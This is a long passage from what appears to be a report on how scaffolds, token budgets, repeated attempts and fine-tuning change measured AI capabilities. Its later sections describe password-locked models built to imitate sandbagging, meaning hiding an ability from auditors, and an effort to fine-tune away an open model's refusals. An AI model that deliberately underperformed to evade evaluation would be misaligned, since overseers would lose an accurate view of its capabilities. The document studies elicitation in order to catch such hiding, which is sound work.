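The result depends on which scaffolds and models are in the data, so it does not mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Suppose two models score 50 and 60 with one scaffold and 52 and 62 with another. The scaffold accounts for about 4% of the variance in these four scores and the model for the rest. Adding a broken scaffold with which the models score 10 and 20 raises the scaffold's share to about 94%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which argues that scaffolds are the main constraint on long tasks, acknowledges that this kind of estimate depends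 on the scaffolds sampled. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python code, and Gundlach and colleagues note that their results are relative to that baseline. Most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark and may be overfitted to it.

METR used a different baseline and found no clear advantage for two elaborate commercial scaffolds. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026 it compared Anthropic's Claude Code with the plain loop on Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

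METR checked whether its test had handicapped the commercial scaffolds. It rescored correct answers that its software had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks, and raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the result. Claude Code and Codex are both designed for use with a person who checks in on the work. METR's tasks had no such person, yet GPT-5 with Codex often ended by offering further help. The comparison covers only two models, and METR thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better with it.

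Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude models scored exceptionally high with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. The two findings are compatible because Claude Code can be far better than a scaffold that forces every action through Python and still no better than a simple loop that already works well. The tasks also differed, so the choice of baseline may not fully explain the difference in results.

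### Which parts help with code

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with a full product, OpenCode, using ten models. They then added parts to the minimal scaffold one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch while running a working copy to see what it does. These are the changes in score, in percentage points:

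| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of old messages | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

General-purpose helper agents also lowered the score. The specialised helpers worked partly by changing how much an agent investigated before writing code. On one program, the minimal agent ran the working copy 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the agent with all the parts ran it 43 times and passed 68%. On another, the minimal agent ran it 3 times and passed 62%, while the agent with all the parts ran it 45 times and passed 75%.

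Compression lowered scores on ProgramBench, although it was one of the two settings behind OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 gain. Its effect probably depends on what it replaces. In ARC Prize's scaffold, it replaced the deletion of history. The minimal scaffold on ProgramBench already kept the full history, so compressing it probably removed requirements the agent still needed.

### Scaffolds written by models

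Qian, Zhao and colleagues (*AI4AI at Test-Time*, 2026) had strong models, the "builders", write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what people in a story believe or want. Each builder saw 195 questions with answers, and the researchers scored its finished scaffold on 3,900. With scaffolds from the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose on average from 48.8% to 75.0%, and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash's from 76.1% to 87.1%.

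The weaker model gained more than twice as many points as the stronger one, but it also had more errors to fix. The scaffolds removed about 51% of its errors and 46% of the stronger model's. Every builder also lowered the stronger model's score on at least one benchmark.

Much of the improvement came from code that the builders wrote to answer questions directly, rather than from the weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. On BigToM, a benchmark generated from templates, code answered about 94% of the questions. In one run, a scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% with code answering practically everything. Qian and colleagues describe scaffolding as recovering ability that a model has but does not reliably use. That may be true when a scaffold fixes the format of an answer, but a score produced by code is evidence about the builder and the benchmark, and we learn little from it about GPT-5.4-mini.

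These scaffolds worked almost as well on the full test as on the sample, dropping about 2 points on average, but the new questions came from the same four benchmarks. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran a harder test of transfer, using ARC-AGI-3 games with different rules. Each model wrote a complete scaffold, played five games with it and revised it twice using the results. The model got no feedback from the other twenty public games. There were 27 independent runs, each with three versions of the scaffold. Every version played all 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

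The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games and by 2.80 on the twenty others, so about a third of the gain carried over. The 95% interval for the gain on the other games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero. Scores on those games rose in 15 runs and fell in 12. Some of these changes are noise, since scores from repeated tests of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

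Individual revisions had much larger effects. GPT-5.6 Sol improved one scaffold's use of memory and its limits on decisions, and the score on the unfamiliar games rose from 29.2% to 53.6% at almost the same cost. In another run, Sol replaced a chain of linked calls with independent calls and a small memory. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score also fell, from 44.0% to 22.0%.

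The models never chose to keep an existing scaffold unchanged. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked whichever of the three versions had done best on the practice games, the average gain on the other games was 4.53 points, with an interval that excludes zero. They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a more cautious process, in which a model proposes minimal edits and runs regression tests to check that they haven't broken anything.

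### Models that depend on a familiar scaffold

Fine-tuning can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested models fine-tuned for coding on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. These are the percentages solved by two of those models and the base models from which developers had trained them:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
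|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned in OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, fine-tuned in OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, the scaffold used in its training. SWE-Lego's tool calls were in a format that OpenCode could not parse, so most of its attempts there contained no usable action and it scored only 8.4%.

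Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences to fine-tuning because the base models' scores vary by fewer points, but the base models also started much lower. The base model Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego lost 29%. Apart from SWE-Lego's format failure in OpenCode, both fine-tuned models still beat their base models in every scaffold. Most of what they learned carried over, though how much they benefited depended heavily on the scaffold.

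*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of models and scaffolds and found that a developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. The choice of scaffold can also change which model scores higher. With the OpenHands scaffold, Claude solved 36 of 63 command-line tasks and GPT solved 31, but with the DSH scaffold, Claude solved 22 and GPT solved 33.

### Repairs, benchmark fit and added ability

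A large gain may come from fixing a defect in the old scaffold, from fitting the new scaffold to the benchmark, or from giving the model a useful ability that it would not have had with a simple, working scaffold.

Transcripts are the best evidence of a scaffold defect. SWE-Lego's unreadable tool calls are an obvious example, and a small repair might add tens of points to the score without making the model any better at programming. Comparison with a simple scaffold that works can also reveal a defect. If an elaborate scaffold beats a defective one but not the simple one, most of its apparent advantage came from the defect.

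Testing a scaffold on new tasks can show whether it was fitted to the benchmark, provided that the tasks are really different. New games exposed the limits of Lehmann and Vahdati's revisions, but the rules written for BigToM would go undetected if the new questions were generated from the same templates. It also helps to replace the model. If the score hardly changes with a much weaker one, the scaffold itself is probably supplying the answers.

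A gain is better evidence of added ability when the baseline is sound and the change contains no answers. The file tools that Hu and colleagues tested meet this standard fairly well, since they are general-purpose and raised scores by about 4 points for models from two developers. In another example, Thangarajah and colleagues had a coding model write its own plan before starting work in Claude Code, which raised its score from 42.8% to 48.2%. A plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, raised the score to 57.8%, but the extra 9.6 points depended on the stronger model's knowledge of how to fix the bug.

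The clearest general gains in these studies are mostly below 10 points, much smaller than the headline differences. Long interactive tasks may be an exception. PRO-LONG's searchable log raised scores by more than 10 points, but this result comes from public ARC-AGI-3 games, and the gain may not be as large elsewhere. Opus's 28-point difference on GAIA is hard to attribute to any one cause because the tools changed along with the design.

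### Will stronger models need scaffolds less?

The evidence that newer models depend less on elaborate scaffolds is strongest for bug fixing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, scored 76.8%, and the much more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6%. A ceiling effect cannot fully explain the small difference, since mini-SWE-agent still failed 23% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues found a similar trend among Qwen models, where OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points to 2.7 as the models improved. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models on this kind of task.

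Very weak models may gain little too, because they cannot use what a scaffold offers. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, let models add written instructions, called skills, to a scaffold as it worked through SWE-bench Verified. For each model they report the largest gain from three different writers:

| Model doing the tasks | Initial score | Largest gain, in points |
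|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

On a separate benchmark for using skills, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts and followed it in 14% of those, while Opus loaded one in 96% of its attempts and followed it in 76% of those.

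In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the choice of skill writer changed the average gain by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the average score ranged from 56% to 88% depending on the builder. The builders could replace the weak model's work with code, while the skills helped only if the model read and followed them.

On harder tasks, however, the choice of scaffold can matter more for stronger models. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode than with the minimal scaffold, and on GAIA's harder questions Opus was more sensitive to the scaffold than Haiku or Sonnet. A stronger model can make better use of tools and helper agents that would confuse a weaker one. The pattern also depends on the scoring rule. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds and found that stronger models varied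 much less across scaffolds when the threshold for success was 0.8. The correlation between model strength and variation was −0.73 at that threshold, but +0.16 when only full marks counted.

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, though they consider the possibility that future models will build the tools they need. They point out that a developer can train a model inside its own scaffold and adjust the two together. The evidence so far is consistent with models needing scaffolds less on familiar types of task but still needing them on harder ones.

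In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% on the unfamiliar games with scaffolds it had written itself. It did about as well on ARC Prize's semi-private games with the provider adapter, which kept its history, and far worse without it. Astra therefore needed its history but had little need for an elaborate scaffold.

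## Capability as a curve over computing budget

To test how well AI models can hack, the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

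If the weights and the setup stay fixed, the score s(M, H, B) depends only on the inference budget B, and a tester can plot it as a curve. A score measured where the curve is still rising is a lower bound on what the model can do in the same setup. Once the curve has flattened, a larger budget would add little, though a different setup might still raise the score.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on AISI's cyber tasks by about the same amount. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens.

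Readers often cannot tell which point on the curve a published score represents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) checked 61 sources that report scores on well-known benchmarks and found that 42 did not state a token limit.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Suppose the agent fixing the login bug has 500,000 tokens. It can use them serially, on one long attempt in which it keeps testing and repairing its own code, so that later steps build on earlier ones. It can also use them in parallel, on ten separate attempts of 50,000 tokens that each start from the original program, which helps when the agent might start badly and never recover.

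The value of extra attempts also depends on how answers are checked. An agent working alone has to judge its own answers, so it may stop too early or replace a right answer with a wrong one. With a perfect checker, often called an oracle, it can keep trying until it succeeds. Some real tasks have a nearly perfect checker. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in worked, and a proof assistant can check a formal proof, but a patient who asks for medical advice usually has no comparable way to check the answer.

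### The AI Security Institute's study

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same simple loop with compaction. They added earlier AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

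A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, the scaffold prompted it to refine its answer or try something substantially different. In one condition, the model saw only the message "Your answer has been saved". In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned, and the attempt ended once an answer was fully correct. A separate model stopped attempts that had begun to repeat the same answer. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. The cyber tests had only a feedback condition, in which models learned when they had succeeded.

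The table gives the average gain in percentage points from raising the budget above the largest one that testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Gain | Curves at the study's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | All six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | Mixed |
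| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | Mostly rising for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | Mixed |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | All six models flat |
| Cyber capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | not compared | 50M | not compared | All ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not compared | 100M | not compared | Three of five models still rising |

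A curve counted as flat if the score was growing by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so one task could change its score by 8 points.

AISI's summary of the research gives much larger gains for software than the table. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and that a larger budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22% on maths and academic tasks. It doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The software figures are compatible with the table because the table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after the models had already made most of the gain.

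Models did clearly better on cyber tasks with budgets above 10 million tokens. In tests AISI published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers The Last Ones and an attack on an industrial control system, found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The person running the model only had to raise the limit to get these gains, which took no special skill.

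The later study did find plateaus on The Last Ones, for the oldest and the newest of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview stopped near the top, where few steps were left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every release period, but that this number has grown over time.

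These curves may not show exactly how each model would perform with a smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran long attempts and recorded when each one first succeeded, so the score at 1 million tokens comes from agents that could use about 10 million. METR (2026) warns that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget in advance. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have skipped some exploration and scored higher.

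### What feedback added

The results without feedback still benefited from a perfect checker, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a real user would have to pick one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

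Under the generous rule, allowing models to resubmit raised success on all five benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Models had no tools on that test, so they had few ways to check an answer themselves. Feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro and made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

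HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget doesn't help. Every model's curve flattened within 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. That explanation is plausible, but models on HealthBench also had no tools, so the result doesn't rule out gains from letting them search the medical literature.

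Resubmission did seem to help on HealthBench, by 14 points on a pass-or-fail version of the score, with most of the gain coming within three submissions. Some of that gain may be luck in the grading. The grader was a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but they do not cancel when only the highest of several scores counts. The same luck could only have made the budget curve rise, so the flat curve is the more reliable finding.

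### Comparing serial and parallel spending

McFadyen and colleagues also used their data to estimate the effect of splitting one attempt's token budget across ten shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, at the full budget, a single attempt succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten succeeded 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath, the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where an attempt needs many tokens before it makes progress.

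Newer models gained less from splitting the computing budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, so a test that allows many short attempts may understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

Results from more recent models show a similar pattern for large tasks. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao et al., 2026) gave agents 12 or 24 hours to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI models. On six of the tasks, it compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using the same total hours of computing. The best of the four short runs reached 103% of the long run's score on small pieces of code, but only 77% on complete systems. The benchmark's private tests were used to identify the best result on both sides, so the lower score on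 complete systems was not due to choosing the wrong short run.

The length of the test affected which model came first. Across all 25 tasks and six models, GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half. Most late gains were small, with a median of about 3% among runs that already had a positive score, but 33 runs improved by more than 10%.

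Some agents would have stopped before making those gains. Infrathon's software prompts an agent to continue if it tries to finish early. In one case, the model GLM 5.3 Flash reported that it had finished, then raised its score by a further 25% after being prompted to continue. A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee a long attempt, and a tester who lets an agent stop the first time it reports being finished may underestimate its ability.

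### How the budget changes time horizons

A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, on 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The number of tokens grew roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person an hour needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and at 0.7 it needs about 18 times as many. AISI's rough rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which is a steeper rise than the exponents imply.

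However, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks and found a modest rank correlation of 0.32. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Most of the 500 tasks fall within a fairly narrow range of difficulty. A broad trend is easier to see in AISI's comparison, which runs from very short tasks to very long ones.

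Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a model's time horizon depends on its token budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. AISI measured these horizons at 80% success, whereas METR usually uses 50%.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months, for example, to about three. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more reliably. Using fewer tokens per task was a less consistent source of improvement.

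The horizons at 50 million tokens are less certain than those at 2.5 million. METR quotes AISI as saying elsewhere that, without the 2.5-million cap, models succeeded so often that a horizon could not be calculated. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that models fail, and few may be left at large budgets. The 14-hour figure is good evidence that the horizon is much longer than 2 hours, but weaker evidence of its exact length.

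A model that reaches a longer horizon with a larger budget is not necessarily wasting computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs: models may be taking on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. In AISI's March tests, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, far less than 14 hours of an expert's time.

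### What fifty attempts are worth

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent answers correctly on 5% of independent attempts (p = 0.05), the probability of at least one correct answer in fifty attempts (k = 50) is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.923.

Someone with a perfect checker can use nearly all of that 92%, but someone who cannot tell which answers are right has to pick one of the fifty at random and will be right 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

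Most real checkers are somewhere in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives what happens when a checker makes mistakes and the user submits a random answer from those it accepts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 0.05 chance of being right and accepted, and a 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 chance of being wrong and accepted. With fifty attempts, the checker will almost certainly accept something, but the submitted answer will be right only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34% of the time. A thousand attempts would not raise this figure, because the expected ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted would stay the same.

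Another option is to submit the most common answer. This works if the model's errors are spread across many different answers, but if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 maths problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and this figure improved little after about 64 attempts.

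The 92% figure also assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate is still 5%, but with fifty attempts per task it solves only about half of all tasks, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 0.497. In a real example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of solving each one at least once in ten attempts. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

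Attempts across a benchmark are not independent, because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. But Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts at any single problem, each from a fresh start, were very close to independent. The formula works for a single problem if p is the success rate on that problem, but the user rarely knows p, and it may be zero.

Answers within one long attempt depend on each other more directly, because the model conditions each new answer on what it has already tried. In McFadyen and colleagues' condition without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model was repeating itself. Switching to another model may not help much. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

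*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimates that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The figure is the reduction in errors when a judge picks the best result from several runs of each of 21 models, and it assumes the judge is never wrong and costs nothing. It is a reasonable estimate for code with thorough tests, but much too optimistic for advice that nobody can readily check.

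Testers assessing a dangerous capability need to consider the consequences of a failed attempt as well as whether an attacker can tell that an attempt has succeeded. A person trying to break an encrypted file can try fifty times and will know when it opens. An intruder on a monitored network may also recognise success, but a failed first attempt could alert the defenders and prevent the other forty-nine.

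### When tokens become cheaper

Users usually limit their spending in dollars rather than tokens. If a user will spend m dollars on a task and each token costs c dollars, the budget is B = m/c tokens. When c falls by a factor of ten, B grows tenfold, and the user moves along the curve with no change to the model or the setup.

In the invented coding example, setup H₃ solved 48% of tasks with 50,000 tokens and 67% with 500,000. Suppose users could afford only the smaller budget when testers examined the model. If the price then fell tenfold, users could buy the larger budget for the same money and solve 67% of tasks with the same weights. The testers' score would still be accurate for 50,000 tokens, but it would understate what an ordinary user could do.

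How quickly the price falls for an existing model is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, but that includes the effect of newer, more efficient models. If the weights don't change, the price can fall only through cheaper hardware, more efficient software for running the model, or lower profit margins, so it probably falls more slowly. METR also cites Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the best available performance still requires higher spending even as any fixed level becomes cheaper.

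Testing at a large budget in advance is affordable for some tasks. At an average of $10 per run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Runs that used a full 500 million tokens could cost ten times as much, and hard tasks may need more than five attempts for a reliable estimate. AISI is developing ways to predict high-budget performance from cheaper runs and to find a "minimum informative budget" at which a model stops solving additional tasks. That budget would be small for HealthBench in the setup AISI used. It is above 50 million tokens for the capture-the-flag tasks, and AISI reports that the latest models score even higher with more than 100 million.

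## Fine-tuning: abilities drawn out and abilities added

Unlike prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It can bring out an ability that testers' prompts did not, because it trains the desired behaviour directly, while a prompt works only if the model happens to respond well to it. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with good answers. It computes the probability the model assigns to each token of an answer, then adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

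Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because researchers rarely know for certain that one is there, so they have built models with known hidden abilities.

### Models built to hide an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote good programs with the password and imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model without it. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

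On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own hidden level, even with many demonstrations. This is a problem for testers if a model's best work is better than any demonstration they can provide.

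Reinforcement learning can train a model without demonstrations, as long as there is a way to recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability because the locked model still occasionally wrote a correct program, which gave the training something to reinforce. It did worse on hard maths problems, which the locked model almost never solved, and it failed completely with a model locked to produce random tokens.

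In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover by combining the password with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal states when it starts on an unwanted answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability fairly well, either by showing worked examples or by writing the first words of the model's reply for it. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, did not work well. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models, and one version that worked only trained the model to stop refusing. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

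Password-locked models stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. A company might train a model to do this to get past an auditor, or a model might do it for reasons of its own. A password is a simple switch, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities might depend on context in more complicated ways. They also found that small models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock if they had been locked from the start of training rather than afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports success with training, but cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Researchers are still building such test models, for example in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026).

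### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

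A further round of reinforcement learning cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left general ability intact. The released model had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. Further training with a web browser and biology data also raised scores, but the model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

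In cybersecurity, the same effort raised the score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four points. They attribute most of the biology gain to the removal of refusals and to browsing, but neither helped much here. The original model never refused these tasks, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to avoid.

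The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the company's own tests and about the same as o3 on outside biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result helped it decide to release the model. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did, including the small training sets and simple scaffolds they used. On the other hand, they compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open models that nobody had fine-tuned in the same way, which probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

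If a model answers correctly once fine-tuning stops it from refusing, it must already have had most of the knowledge. When a model improves after months of training with a browser, it is much less clear whether the training drew out an existing ability or added a new one.

### Was success already within reach?

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across typical inputs, and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. For translating French words, they consider it reasonable to tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to give it a French–English dictionary in the prompt. They note that this definition of possession leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning brings out.

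Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a test that covers fine-tuning. They ask whether the base model, meaning the model before the training in question, could already produce the behaviour with realistic amounts of sampling, search and training. The test needs these limits because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so any base model could in principle produce any behaviour. Li and Liu call what the model can produce within the limits its "accessible support". Training counts as elicitation if it makes accessible behaviour more likely, and as creation if it makes new behaviour accessible.

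They use a standard formula to show how far mere reweighting can go. If reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, the ideal result gives an answer y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here p₀(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, R(y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1. The odds of a right answer then grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model was right once in a thousand attempts, the trained model is right about 96% of the time. If it was right once in a billion, the trained model is right about once in 45,000, assuming a right answer came up during training and was rewarded.

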